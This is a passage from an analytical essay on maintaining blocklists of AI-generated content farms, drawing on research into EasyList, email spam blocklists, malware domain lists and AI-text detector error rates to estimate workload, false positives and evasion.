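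These figures don't measure slop, because a score of 0.2 can mean that a person wrote the article and had a chatbot polish it, and few subscribers would want such an article blocked. The researchers also counted pages, while most blocklists cover whole sites.

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts "AI content farms", which are closer to what maintainers look for. These are news and information sites that appear to be written by people but have a substantial share of AI-generated content that they don't disclose. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006 of them, more than double the total a year earlier, and the count was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

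Even this is probably a small part of the total. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. That is five times NewsGuard's count for 16 languages. Manach may well use looser criteria, but I would be surprised if they explained the whole gap.

### Nine years of EasyList

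EasyList, the general-purpose list that Adblock Plus turns on by default, is the best-documented case of a volunteer list growing large. It grew from 3,250 filters in November 2009 to more than 73,000 in December 2018 (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks*, 2019). Over those nine years, 27 editors maintained it, and by the end more than 173 million devices were using it.

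*Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) found that the five most active contributors made 77 per cent of all changes to EasyList, although more than 6,000 people had registered on its forum. The forum collected 23,240 topics reporting errors in nine years, or about seven a day. When editors acted on a report, they published the fix after 2.09 days on average. A few volunteers can evidently serve a huge audience, provided reports don't arrive faster than they can handle them.

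Many of the rules that volunteers added to EasyList did little for the typical web user. Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018, half of them among the 5,000 most popular and half from further down the rankings. They recorded every request the pages made and checked which EasyList rules would have matched. Of the rules that block requests or make exceptions, 90.16 per cent never matched anything.

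The nine-tenths figure is a better guide to how many rules an ordinary reader never needs than to how many no longer work. The researchers browsed from servers on the east coast of the United States and opened at most a few pages per site, so a rule for a newspaper outside their sample counted as unused even if it worked.

New rules also matched less often than old ones. Editors added about 30 a day during the study, and the new rules that matched anything did so 0.65 times a day on average, compared with 6.14 for the older ones. One rule from 2010, which covers images and similar items with `.com/ads/` in their address, matched 748,330 times. Maintainers of AI lists have no similarly broad rule, because the address of an AI content farm rarely shows what it is. laylavish tried keyword rules but had to make them optional because they ignored context. An AI list therefore has to grow roughly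 in proportion to the number of sites it covers.

Rules pile up because readers may report a missed advertisement, but nobody complains about a rule for a site that closed years ago. To delete such a rule safely, an editor has to establish that no page still needs it, so leaving it in is easier. Snyder and colleagues compared the list day by day and counted 124,615 rules added over nine years and 52,146 removed. Half of the removed rules had been there for more than 3.8 years.

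The unused rules cause a problem on phones. At the time of the study, Apple's iOS accepted at most 50,000 rules from an ad blocker, and EasyList's blocking rules took up about 40,000 of them. That left little room for the regional lists that readers of other languages also need.

Those regional lists are often worse to begin with. In *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions*, Sjösten, Snyder and colleagues (2020) argue that a crowdsourced list needs a large or affluent crowd. Readers of French, German, Japanese, Hindi and Russian have well-maintained lists, but the researchers found poor ones for Albania, Hungary and Sri Lanka. A small crowd reports fewer missed advertisements and fewer pages broken by bad rules.

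AI lists are likely to repeat this pattern. NewsGuard pays its analysts, but the 16 languages in its count still do not include Albanian, Hungarian, Sinhala or Tamil. Generating an article in Hungarian costs about as much as generating one in English, so slop publishers do not face a similar labour shortage.

### Handing out the file

A popular list is also expensive to distribute, even as a text file. In 2022 EasyList's traffic rose from a couple of terabytes a day to 10 or 20 times that, according to AdGuard's *EasyList is in trouble and so are many ad blockers*. The extra requests came from Android devices in India. AdGuard, which makes ad blockers and had faced the same problem a year earlier, traced the problem to browsers built on an apparently abandoned open-source project. These browsers downloaded the list every time they started, which on a phone can be many times a day.

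EasyList relied on Cloudflare, a web content delivery company, but was not on a plan that allowed so much traffic. Cloudflare slowed all requests for the file, so downloading it took about five minutes. Many ad blockers could not get updates at all. The volunteers could not afford the more expensive plan, and moving the list to a new address would have disrupted hundreds of other projects that fetched it from the old one. Cloudflare eventually helped resolve the overload.

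AdGuard's own users noticed nothing, because AdGuard keeps copies of the lists on its own servers. Keeping copies is the obvious remedy for AI lists too, since a search engine that adopts a volunteer list can download it once and apply it to millions of searches. But a maintainer whose list becomes popular through browser extensions can't control how often badly written software downloads it.

### How email lists stopped waiting for complaints

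Maintainers of email blocklists faced far more mail than any group of people could read, and spam traps let them list senders without reading the messages. A maintainer can set up a trap on a domain that nobody uses, or collect the mail sent to non-existent users at a real one. Software then groups the messages by sending address and lists every address that sends more than a set number to the traps within a set period (Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, 2010, *Improving Spam Blacklisting Through Dynamic Thresholding and Speculative Aggregation*). For example, a maintainer might list any address that sends five messages to the traps in a day.

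Sinha and colleagues ran spam traps on 11 domains for four weeks in early 2009 and received 13.9 million messages from 1.9 million addresses. The traps collected about half a million messages a day without anyone having to judge them.

However, about 57 per cent of the spam arriving at a university department came from addresses that none of the researchers' traps had recorded. Adding more traps helped less and less. One trap domain missed 71.5 per cent, eight missed 58.2 per cent, and the last three barely changed the result. Most of the unrecorded addresses had sent the department a single message.

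A trap hit also doesn't prove the source is bad. One of the 11 domains received 1.3 million messages from 18 addresses, all belonging to Gmail. The messages were spam, but listing those addresses would have blocked a lot of ordinary mail. Maintainers therefore keep allowlists of big mail services, the email equivalent of mixed domains.

Expiry handles the other half of the workload, removing old entries. Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala report in *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting* that an address stays on a list for anywhere from 30 minutes to more than a year, depending on the problem. Letting entries expire creates little work when traps do the listing, because the traps can automatically relist an address that goes back to spamming. EasyList's editors had no automatic way to restore rules. If they had let rules expire, people would have had to notice and report the same advertisements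 again.

### How long a listing takes

Even with traps, lists were often late. Ramachandran and colleagues watched two large traps in March 2007 and checked whether each sender was on Spamhaus or SpamCop, two leading lists, when its message arrived. At one trap, 35 per cent of the spam came from addresses that were on neither list. A month later, addresses responsible for 20 per cent of the spam were still unlisted. At the other trap, the figures were 10 and 8.5 per cent.

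Some of the delay was deliberate. Many maintainers waited for several reports before listing an address, and some checked by hand. This protected innocent senders but gave spammers more time, and many spammers needed little. In slides for network operators, Feamster reported that 65 per cent of the infected machines in one network mailed a given domain only once in 18 months. A mail operator who relied only on its own past mail could not have blocked those machines, because they never mailed it again. This is a strong argument for sharing lists, but a shared list helps only the operators a spammer has not yet reached.

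Lists of malicious websites are a closer comparison for AI lists, because their entries are mostly domains. Kührer, Rossow and Holz, in *Paint it Black*, ran more than 300,000 malware samples in a controlled environment, noted which domains they contacted, and measured how long public lists took to add them. The differences were large:

- Abuse.ch, whose lists each tracked one particular family of malware, added 80.2 per cent of the domains within a week.
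- MW-Domains, a broader list, needed at least 30 days for 39.7 per cent.
- UrlBlacklist, which combined user submissions with other lists, needed more than a month for 53.5 per cent.

These percentages cover only domains that the lists eventually added, and some of those domains were probably active before the researchers saw them, so the real delays were longer. UrlBlacklist also removed only 281 domains in more than two years. At the end of the study it contained 127,745 domains, of which 72 per cent were no longer registered.

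The narrow lists' advantage is encouraging for volunteers. A maintainer who follows one family of malware learns its patterns, and someone who follows one network of AI content farms could do the same.

### Reviews per day against sites per day

By a rough estimate, five volunteers who each give an hour a day could just keep up with NewsGuard's upper figure of 500 new sites a month, or about 17 a day. If checking a site takes 15 minutes, which is enough to read a few articles, look up the authors and write down a reason, the team can check 20 sites a day.

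But NewsGuard's figure includes only the sites it finds, and more may be appearing. If ten times as many appear, the team faces 170 a day and can check 12 per cent of them. The backlog then grows by 150 sites a day, or about 55,000 a year. Keeping up would take 43 volunteers instead of five.

Old entries also need rechecking, since sites change owners and domains lapse. If the team rechecks every entry once a year, a list of 7,300 entries takes up all 20 daily reviews and can't grow any further. Yearly rechecks of EasyList's 73,000 entries would take 200 reviews a day, which may be why volunteers rarely attempt them.

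The outlook is better if a few sites draw most of the traffic. Suppose the second most visited new site gets half as many visits as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. Suppose also that the team checks the most visited sites first, and that every site it checks is slop and gets listed.

| New sites a day | Share of sites the team checks | Share of visits those sites would have drawn |
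|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 100% |
| 170 | 12% | 63% |
| 1,700 | 1.2% | 45% |

A hundredfold increase in sites therefore cuts the share of visits the team can cover by little more than half. This supports popcar's strategy of listing only sites that reach the first few pages of search results. User reports also help, because sites with many readers tend to attract many complaints.

Nobody seems to have measured how concentrated the traffic to AI content farms is. Spam was less concentrated than the table assumes this traffic to be. In the email logs of Ramachandran and colleagues, the top 15 per cent of spamming addresses sent about half the spam. If visits to content farms were concentrated to the same degree, checking the busiest 12 per cent of sites would cover somewhat less than half of the visits.

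Delay reduces the benefit further. If a site's traffic halves every week, as it might after a burst of clicks from a news feed, a listing added after one week prevents half of the visits. The 63 per cent in the table falls to about 31 per cent. After four weeks, 6 per cent of a site's visits are left to prevent.

But the calculation treats every site as a separate case, when many share an operator. According to Jordaan, fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites that Manach found, an average of at least 25 sites each. A volunteer who identifies one operator's network could therefore list dozens of sites after a single investigation.

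Sinha and colleagues tested a similar shortcut for email. Their software blocked a whole range of addresses when enough addresses in it had sent spam, but exempted ranges that the local network often sent mail to. At a false positive rate below 0.5 per cent, it caught five times as much spam as the conventional method. Exemptions matter for websites too, because an operator of content farms may also own a legitimate site. A reader's bookmarks or browsing history might show which sites to exempt.

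### Is there a spam trap for AI content?

A spam trap works because spammers send mail to addresses they know nothing about. Publishers of AI content wait for search engines and readers to find their pages, so a maintainer can't collect those pages by leaving an unused mailbox open.

The closest equivalent to a trap hit is a chatbot's error message left in a published article. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) treat numerous such messages as evidence that a site publishes AI content without significant human oversight. The messages are very good evidence, and software can search for them automatically. But they expose only careless publishers, because a simple text search is enough to find and delete them, so a site without error messages may still publish AI content that nobody reviews.

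In early 2024, Manach's Google Alerts, which notify people of new pages on a chosen subject, began linking to unfamiliar news sites. He discovered that their journalists did not exist. The alerts found the sites for him, but he still had to investigate them.

A maintainer could also ask a newspaper to put a harmless invented detail, such as a fictitious street name, into an article and then see which sites repeat it. This could work because many of the French sites translate or paraphrase real journalism. Mapmakers have long used invented details to catch copyists. A match would show that a site copies without checking, which is arguably what readers object to, but not whether a person or a machine did the copying. Few editors are likely to agree, because the newspaper would have to publish something false.

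### What detectors change

Without a true trap, the main way to save labour is to have a detector find candidates and people confirm them. NewsGuard already does this. Detection software from Pangram Labs identifies sites where a substantial portion of the content appears to be AI-generated, and NewsGuard's analysts review them and remove false positives. Under NewsGuard's criteria, the analysts still have to judge whether a site discloses its use of AI and whether an average reader would take its articles for human work.

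If a detector cut the review time per site from 15 minutes to three, the five volunteers could check 100 sites a day instead of 20. With 170 new sites a day and the same concentrated traffic, their coverage would rise from 63 to 91 per cent of visits. But they would have to trust the detector to some extent, because a review that didn't rely on it would still take 15 minutes.

Volunteers can trust an AI detector more on some domains than on others. Open Pangram flagged about 0.5 per cent of .edu pages as machine-generated before ChatGPT existed and about 1 per cent in 2026. If its error rate has not changed, roughly half of the .edu pages it flags today are human-written. On .com, where it flags far more pages, about one in ten flagged pages would be human-written.

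Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a second detector, Pangram's commercial model, and the two models agreed on 96 per cent of them. This is a useful check but not a conclusive one, because most pages are human-written and easy to agree on. Disagreement on 4 per cent of all pages is a lot when the detectors flag only about 10 per cent.

Volunteers who list whole sites are in a better position than those who judge single pages, because they can check a sample of pages. A detector that wrongly flags one human-written page in 100 is very unlikely to flag most of a 20-page human-written sample by chance. But its errors may not be random. If a site's only author writes like a chatbot, the detector could wrongly flag nearly every page, and the volunteer would then need other evidence, such as whether the author is a real person.

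Detectors can also do worse on new material than their developers expect. When Sjösten and colleagues built software to recognise advertisements from their appearance, 95.5 per cent of the images it flagged in the original data were advertisements. On pages they collected a few months later, only 48.8 per cent were. They raised this to 92 per cent by adding information about how each image was loaded and where it was on the page, but the improved version found only 75 per cent of the advertisements. They accepted this because they thought blocking only advertisements was more important than blocking all of them. For the three underserved regions, the resulting rules blocked 3,349 further items on 6,475 pages, without needing a larger crowd.

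Software may help most with the old entries. It can check every night which listed domains still exist, and run a detector on a fresh sample of their pages. Volunteers would then only have to look at sites that had changed, and the ceiling of 7,300 entries would no longer apply.

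## How often do lists hit the wrong target?

In the best-documented test of email blocklists, the better ones wrongly matched less than 1 per cent of legitimate mail and the worst matched nearly 10 per cent. The volunteers who list AI websites do not seem to publish comparable figures, so the older email lists are the best guide to how often such lists err and why.

### Four spam lists at one university

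For *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian tested four DNSBLs (NJABL, SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus) in June 2008 on the mail of an academic network with more than 7,000 machines. For about ten days they copied the traffic at the network's gateway, reassembled the messages, and looked up the sending addresses on each list. They recorded 1,074,508 delivered emails.

To count errors, they also had to know which messages were spam. They couldn't read a million emails, so they classified every message that scored above SpamAssassin's default threshold of 5 as spam, which was about 80 per cent of the total, and the rest as legitimate.

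| List | Legitimate messages wrongly matched | Addresses sending legitimate mail wrongly matched | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |

NJABL made few mistakes because it matched almost nothing. A mail operator who rejected every message on a list would have blocked about 1,300 of the sample's roughly 215,000 legitimate messages with Spamhaus and about 20,000 with SORBS. SORBS also caught much less spam, so about one in 16 of the messages it matched was legitimate, compared with about one in 400 for Spamhaus.

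The error rates are much higher when counted by sender than by message. Spamhaus wrongly matched 0.6 per cent of legitimate messages, but 5.2 per cent of the addresses that sent them. The ten busiest senders accounted for 80 per cent of the legitimate mail, so a maintainer who keeps those ten off the list will have a low error rate per message, even if many small senders are listed by mistake. The rate per sender is more relevant to a small firm that runs its own mail server.

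### How good was the reference?

These results depend on SpamAssassin's accuracy. The researchers tested it on four hand-sorted mailboxes, where it marked about 0.5 per cent of legitimate mail as spam and let through about 5 per cent of the spam.

Missing five per cent of spam matters a lot when most mail is spam. Of every 100 messages on this network, roughly 84 would have been spam, and SpamAssassin would have let through four of those and the 16 legitimate ones. About a fifth of the mail that the researchers counted as legitimate may therefore have been spam that a blocklist would have been right to match.

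To test for this, Sinha and colleagues checked whether the lists agreed. If several lists match the same supposedly legitimate message, SpamAssassin has probably mislabelled it. The lists mostly did not agree. SORBS matched 9.5 per cent of legitimate mail, including 8.5 percentage points that neither Spamhaus nor SpamCop matched. This suggests that most of SORBS's apparent errors were real.

The researchers may also have erred in the other direction, by counting a list's mistakes as successes. SpamAssassin can itself consult blocklists and add points to a message's score for a listing. The researchers used a default configuration and do not mention switching those tests off. If the tests were on, a listing could have pushed a legitimate message over the spam threshold.

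The figures near the threshold are consistent with this. When the researchers raised the threshold from 5.0 to 5.5, Spamhaus's false positive rate rose from 0.6 to 4.0 per cent and SpamCop's from 2.3 to 5.7, while NJABL's stayed at 0.2. Evidently a lot of mail from listed addresses scored just over 5. Spamhaus's true rate could be under 1 per cent or about 4 per cent, depending on whether those messages were spam, which we can't tell from the scores alone. SORBS had a high false positive rate at every threshold.

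A later figure for another list falls in the same range. Spam Resource, a blog about email delivery, relayed a 2011 test in which the list UCEPROTECT matched 1.7 per cent of legitimate mail. It also explained why Lashback's list had done poorly. That list contains addresses that mailed somebody who had already unsubscribed, and a big internet provider's mail server will eventually do that for some customer. So even if the entries are accurate, they are a poor reason to reject all of a provider's mail.

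### Nine years of mistakes in EasyList

For ad blocking, the main evidence is complaints posted on EasyList's forum between 2009 and 2018. Alrizah and colleagues linked 5,284 of these complaints to the change an editor made in response. Of those, 3,700 were about advertisements that EasyList had missed, and 1,584, or 30 per cent, were about legitimate content that it had blocked.

The 30 per cent is a share of complaints and a poor measure of how often EasyList is wrong. People install an ad blocker to get rid of advertisements, so they notice any that remain. A missing menu is easier to overlook, and a reader who does notice it may blame the website.

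The researchers also recreated each error to find out how long it had lasted. They applied two versions of EasyList to an archived copy of the page, the last version before the fix and the one that contained the fix. Anything that only the older version blocked had been blocked by mistake. For example, if the older version blocked three advertisements and a menu, and the newer version blocked only the advertisements, then blocking the menu was the error. They then checked earlier copies of the page and earlier versions of the list to find when the faulty rule and the content it wrongly blocked were first present at the same time.

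This worked in 570 cases. More than half of the errors had lasted over a month before anyone reported them, and fewer than a quarter had lasted less than four days. The repair time of 2.09 days mentioned earlier is the average for wrongly blocked content, while missed advertisements took 6.05 days. The editors clearly took false positives seriously, but they were unaware of an error for most of the time it existed. The real delays are probably even longer, because the data exclude errors that nobody reported.

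Anonymous visitors and new forum members filed 57 per cent of the reports about wrongly blocked content, but only 31 per cent of those about missed advertisements. Maintainers of AI lists should probably expect the same pattern, and they will miss many of their mistakes if only regulars know how to use the forum or GitHub page for reporting them.

### More recent measurements

Repair times are longer in newer data. El Hajj Chehade, Siby and Troncoso (2024), in *SINBAD*, collected complaints about broken pages from three ad-blocking projects and measured how long each took to resolve. The average was 14 days for EasyList, 36 for uBlock Origin and 5 for AdGuard.

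The two studies cover overlapping years and measure different things, so they don't show that EasyList's editors became seven times slower. Alrizah and colleagues only counted a fix if the editor made it within a day of replying on the forum. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues measured the time until the case was closed, and 18 per cent of the EasyList cases took several attempts. Their EasyList average also has a standard deviation of 194 days, so a few complaints that stayed open for years must account for much of it. Many people probably got a fix within days, while a minority waited for months.

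Broken pages also seem to be less common than the number of complaints suggests. In the preliminary study *From Blocking to Breaking*, Roongta, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had software visit websites with and without an ad blocker and try the buttons, links, menus and login elements. Something stopped working on 0.67 per cent of the sites, or about two out of 300, so the true rate could easily be 2 per cent. The software also did not try to fill in forms. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the problems people report, such as a video that won't play, appear only after someone interacts with the page, so a quick visit would miss them.

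*Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (Deri and Fusco, 2023) found no false positives in six free lists of dangerous IP addresses. The study monitored an Italian hosting provider and a university in northern Europe, and none of the visiting addresses that its software rated as harmless or nearly so was on any of the lists. But even the best list contained only 50.5 per cent of the machines scanning the provider's network for weaknesses, and 14.6 per cent of those scanning the university's. Combining it with the next two lists added less than half a percentage point.

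Deri and Fusco conclude that maintainers of these lists prefer missing an attacker to listing an innocent address. That is reasonable if subscribers automatically block every match. But the test covers only addresses that visited the two networks. The researchers did not examine the listed addresses that never attacked either network, and some of those could be mistakes.

Other lists disagree so much that it is hard to say what would count as a mistake. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three free lists of dangerous domains with a week of lookups by users of a research and education network. Of the 1.79 million different names in those lookups, one list matched 2,907, another 236 and the third 27. No name was on all three. One maintainer kept blocking a popular domain that another deliberately left unblocked.

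Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a list of phishing sites and a list of malware sites should differ. But Plonka and colleagues found that the lists rarely make it easy to see why a name is there, and that maintainers do not share a definition of "threat". Without a reason for each entry, an outsider can count how often two lists disagree but can't tell which one is wrong. popcar avoids this problem by publishing an explanation for each entry, at least for a list of a few hundred lines.

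### Listing more than the offence

Many of these false positives happen because a maintainer responds to spam, an advertisement or a junk article by listing something bigger, such as the whole mail server, every address that contains a certain word, or the entire website. The listing then blocks everything else it covers.

Sinha and colleagues found, for example, that SORBS listed six Google mail servers that had sent a lot of legitimate mail to the university. In the researchers' test messages, Yahoo and AOL included the address of the user's computer, while Gmail's web interface left it out. A maintainer who received spam through Yahoo could therefore list the spammer's computer, but with Gmail the only address to list was Google's. This would explain the listings, though the researchers don't claim to know that it was SORBS's reason.

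When ad-blocking lists block too much, the cause is usually an overly broad pattern. Alrizah and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the errors they recreated to EasyList's editors, mostly because of broad rules. They attribute the rest to web designers who gave legitimate content a name that EasyList already blocked. Of the faulty rules that stopped requests, 68 per cent matched a fragment of an address, which can appear on many unrelated sites.

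Editors have good reason to write broad rules, which protect far more people than narrow ones. *Blocked or Broken?* (Smith, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a tracking script that a maintainer finds on one website. A rule that blocks the script only there is safe, because the maintainer can reload the page to check that it still works, but the script goes on tracking people everywhere else. A rule that blocks it on every site stops that tracking but may also break pages that depend on the script, and the maintainer won't find out which ones until millions of people have downloaded the rule.

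Smith and colleagues think more volunteers would not solve this, because the web is too large for people to test. They trained software to predict whether a rule will break a particular page. Given one page that a rule breaks and one that it doesn't, the software assigns the broken page a higher risk score about 88 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help maintainers decide where to look first, but not to approve rules without human review.

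Blocking by IP address can do far more damage, since one address may serve many websites. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, a 2020 study of web hosting, found that almost half of the blocklisted addresses hosted a single domain. Blocking any of the others also cuts off at least one more domain, and sometimes a great many. According to Cloudflare, internet providers in Austria had to block 11 of its addresses under a court order against 14 websites accused of copyright infringement, and thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable there for two days. Subscribers to any blocklist that contained those addresses would lose access to the same sites.

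Readers can share an address too. Internet providers that are short of addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one, usually without their knowledge. Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 article on Cloudflare's blog, that websites using Cloudflare restrict shared addresses three times as often as others. Automated traffic doesn't seem to justify the difference. Automated programs made 4.8 per cent of the requests from the median shared address and 4.7 per cent from the median unshared one, and the average was lower for shared addresses. Sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, where providers got few addresses, so people in poorer countries bear more of these errors.

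### Sources that are both good and bad

Some of these errors may be hard to avoid because maintainers may be unable to reliably classify sources that send both good and bad mail. In August 2009, Rossow, Czerwinski and colleagues compared an anti-spam company's allowlist of about 12,000 trusted mail senders with four blocklists in *Detecting Gray in Black and White*. On an average day, 6.3 per cent of the trusted senders were also on at least one blocklist.

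Often both lists were partly right. A spammer who steals one customer's password can send spam through a respectable provider. Somebody who forwards all mail from an old account to a new one also forwards the spam, which makes the old provider look like the sender.

The researchers tried to sort these senders automatically. Their software raised an address's score if its name looked like a mail server's, and lowered it if the name looked like a home connection's or if other blocklists included the address. They compared the scores with the mail each address had sent. Among the 1,538 clear cases, the software was wrong 45 per cent of the time, and 680 of the senders it classed as bad had sent more than 90 per cent legitimate mail. Rossow and colleagues concluded that nobody could sort these senders without knowing them individually. That may be too pessimistic, since the software didn't analyse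 the messages themselves, but the result is a reason not to judge a mixed source by its reputation on other lists.

Such senders accounted for only about one in 6,300 lookups at a blocklist server the team monitored. Mixed websites probably make up a much bigger share of what AI lists deal with, because a publisher can add AI articles to an established site at very little cost.

### One author and a whole domain

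One example is the pull request mentioned earlier, which would have blocked a whole domain over one author's partly AI-generated output. Forum members at Privacy Guides, a website about privacy tools, discussed it in the thread *uBlock Origin filter list to block AI generated content and websites*.

Suppose the site has ten authors with 50 articles each, and this one used AI for half of theirs. Blocking the domain removes 25 AI-generated articles and 475 human-written ones, so 95 per cent of the articles subscribers lose are false positives, including everything by the other nine authors. Listing the 25 articles separately would avoid this, but the contributor would have to find every one and update the list whenever the author published another. If the site keeps each author's work in its own directory, a single rule can cover the author, but it would also block their 25 human-written articles.

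One forum member would rather put up with some false positives than waste time on AI slop. That is a fair preference for a reader, who can usually find other pages on the same subject and loses little when one is wrongly hidden. But the nine other authors lose readers, get nothing in return, and had no part in the decision. Another member, worried about censorship, wanted such filters to be optional and to let people choose between hiding a site and seeing a warning. A warning would reduce the harm here because readers could still open the 475 good articles.

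Maintainers can also adjust what they list, as laylavish, popcar and Kagi already do for mixed sites. All three policies depend on someone being able to tell which pages are AI-generated.

### Can anyone tell what AI wrote?

Many readers use style to judge whether text is AI-written. In a study for Pew Research Center, Bestvater and colleagues counted four supposed signs of AI writing on English-language webpages. The figures below are averages per 10,000 words.

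| Sign | January 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words that AI models favour, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| Contrasts of the type "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

All four have become more common, which is good evidence that AI has changed the web as a whole but much weaker evidence about any one page. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, people had written nearly everything in the sample, yet a 1,000-word page already contained more than three of those commas and one of the "AI" words on average. A volunteer who listed sites for these features would have listed many sites written by people. The contrasts have increased fastest, but even in 2026 they appear only about once every 4,000 words, so most short articles will contain none, whoever wrote them.

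Meeting the supposed author doesn't always help either, as GQ found with Slime Dot.

Detectors pick up subtler patterns than these, but Bestvater and colleagues acknowledge that detectors sometimes misclassify individual documents, both human-written and machine-generated. Open Pangram flagged 1.09 per cent of .com pages and 0.57 per cent of .edu pages from January 2021. These figures serve as an estimate of its false-alarm rate because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

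In January 2026 the detector flagged 935 of every 10,000 .com pages. At the 2021 rate, about 109 of those, or 12 per cent, would be false alarms. On .edu it flagged only 103 of every 10,000 pages, and about 57 of those, or 55 per cent, would be false alarms. The share is higher on .edu, even though the detector makes fewer mistakes there, because .edu has much less AI text.

The .edu estimate is very rough because it rests on about 11 flagged pages in 2021 and 16 in 2026. In the other three samples from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged between 0.34 and 0.64 per cent of .edu pages, which would put the share of wrong flags anywhere from 33 to 62 per cent. The .com estimate barely changes with the choice of early sample. Both estimates assume that the false-alarm rate has stayed the same since 2021. It may have risen, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose could start to write like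 it.

A volunteer who runs a detector on reported pages will make a smaller share of wrong flags than one who scans the web at random. Suppose that half of the pages readers report are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 reports, it would flag 450 AI-generated pages and five human-written ones, so only about 1 per cent of its flags would be wrong. In practice the figure would be higher, because readers report human-written pages that sound like a chatbot, and those are the pages most likely to fool a detector.

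The same method would work for images and music, where a maintainer could run a detector on pictures or songs older than the generators and count the false alarms. They could also test the volunteers by slipping some undated articles from 2019 into the queue and counting how many the volunteers call AI-generated. These tests would take almost no effort and would give subscribers an error rate, which most lists don't provide now.

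### What a threshold can fix

Checking many pages of a site evens out a detector's random errors, but not errors caused by one author's style. Under a rule modelled on Kagi's, a site with 20 pages is listed if a detector flags more than 80 per cent of them, or at least 17. If all 20 pages are human-written and errors fall on them at random, even a detector that wrongly flags half of all human-written pages would get the site listed only about once in 800 tries.

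If one person wrote the whole site, however, the relevant figure is the detector's error rate on that person's writing. That rate could be far above the usual 1 per cent, perhaps because the author learned English from textbooks or writes to a rigid template.

| Detector's error rate on this author | Chance that the site gets listed |
|---|---|
| 1% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 11% |
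| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 87% |

At a 90 per cent error rate, the threshold barely protects the author. Checking 100 pages instead of 20 raises the chance of a wrong listing above 99 per cent, and the maintainer will feel more confident in the listing.

People who run a site alone face the greatest risk. On a site with five equally productive authors, one whose style triggers false positives can account for at most a fifth of the pages, so the 80 per cent rule protects everyone. A personal blog has no other authors' pages to lower the share that is wrongly flagged.

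The maintainer can check for this error by running the detector on any articles the author published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Testing more pages of the same kind won't reveal it. If the detector flags most of the older articles too, the author is probably a person who writes like a chatbot, and the maintainer should leave the site off the list.

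## How do those who are listed respond?

People on a blocklist can evade it, change the behaviour that got them listed, or leave the business. Some also sue or pay for an exception. Evasion is by far the best documented response. The best example of changed behaviour comes from email, where thousands of administrators closed mail servers that spammers had been using. There is very little evidence that listings drive anyone out of business.

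### Moving to a new address

The simplest way to evade a list of domains is to use one that is not on it yet. EasyList's editors added the first domain belonging to a single advertising network, PopAds, in September 2016. By January 2019, they had added 8,541 PopAds domains, about ten a day, and removed only 38.

Alrizah and colleagues tested whether such listings worked, using up to four years of traffic data on 6,903 ad-server domains from Alexa, a web analytics service. They found that 52 per cent of the domains lost their traffic within three days of listing. Ad blockers fetched a new copy of EasyList every four days at the time, so the timing suggests the list was responsible.

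But 84 per cent of those domains had gone onto the list on the day their traffic began. Some networks generated domain names at random, and EasyList's contributors ran software that watched certain websites for new domains. Such a network presumably expected to lose each domain within days and probably moved its traffic to the next one. The 52 per cent is therefore evidence that listed domains often died quickly, but not that the networks behind them lost much business.

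For 1,400 domains, the researchers compared 30 traffic records from before listing with 30 from afterwards, and 61 per cent showed a statistically significant difference. The test presumably left out throwaway domains, because a domain listed on its first day has no earlier records. The other 39 per cent did not necessarily evade the list. Most people had no ad blocker, so a domain could lose every EasyList subscriber without much change in its total traffic.

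Snyder and colleagues saw advertisers move material from 100 domains to 157 others. Advertisers also change the rest of the ad's address, rename the parts of a page that hold their ads, or deliver ads from the website's own domain. This last tactic is especially awkward for maintainers, because a rule against that domain would block the site as well.

EasyList's editors responded to renamed page elements much more slowly than to new domains. They had no software to track these changes, so a reader had to notice and report the ad again. In the 553 cases that Alrizah and colleagues could identify, the editors took 10.3 days on average. About 88 per cent of the 311 websites involved were customers of one network, Yavli. Anyone who worked out Yavli's method could have dealt with hundreds of sites at once, much as a volunteer could deal with most French AI news sites through the few hundred operators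 behind them.

Those operators, too, often switch to new web addresses after someone exposes them, according to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). Manach keeps his full list of their sites secret so that he can go on following them. Volunteers who publish a blocklist as a text file can't keep its entries secret, so operators can see when a site has been added and move it. Publishers can also alter AI-generated text so that detectors no longer recognise it.

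### Exceptions and broken pages

Old exception rules are valuable to advertisers because they override EasyList's blocking rules. An exception applies to a domain rather than its owner, so if a company lets its registration lapse, whoever takes over the domain also gets the exception.

EasyList's editors made an exception for shackvideo.com in November 2010. The domain's registration ended in May 2016, and somebody then used the domain to deliver advertisements until the editors noticed in January 2017. The editors cleared out dead exceptions by hand every two or three months, removing 353 domains in nine years. Exceptions that are too broad can also be exploited. The editors wrote one in January 2014 that matched unintended addresses, and did not discover until November 2016 that a news site was using it to show ads.

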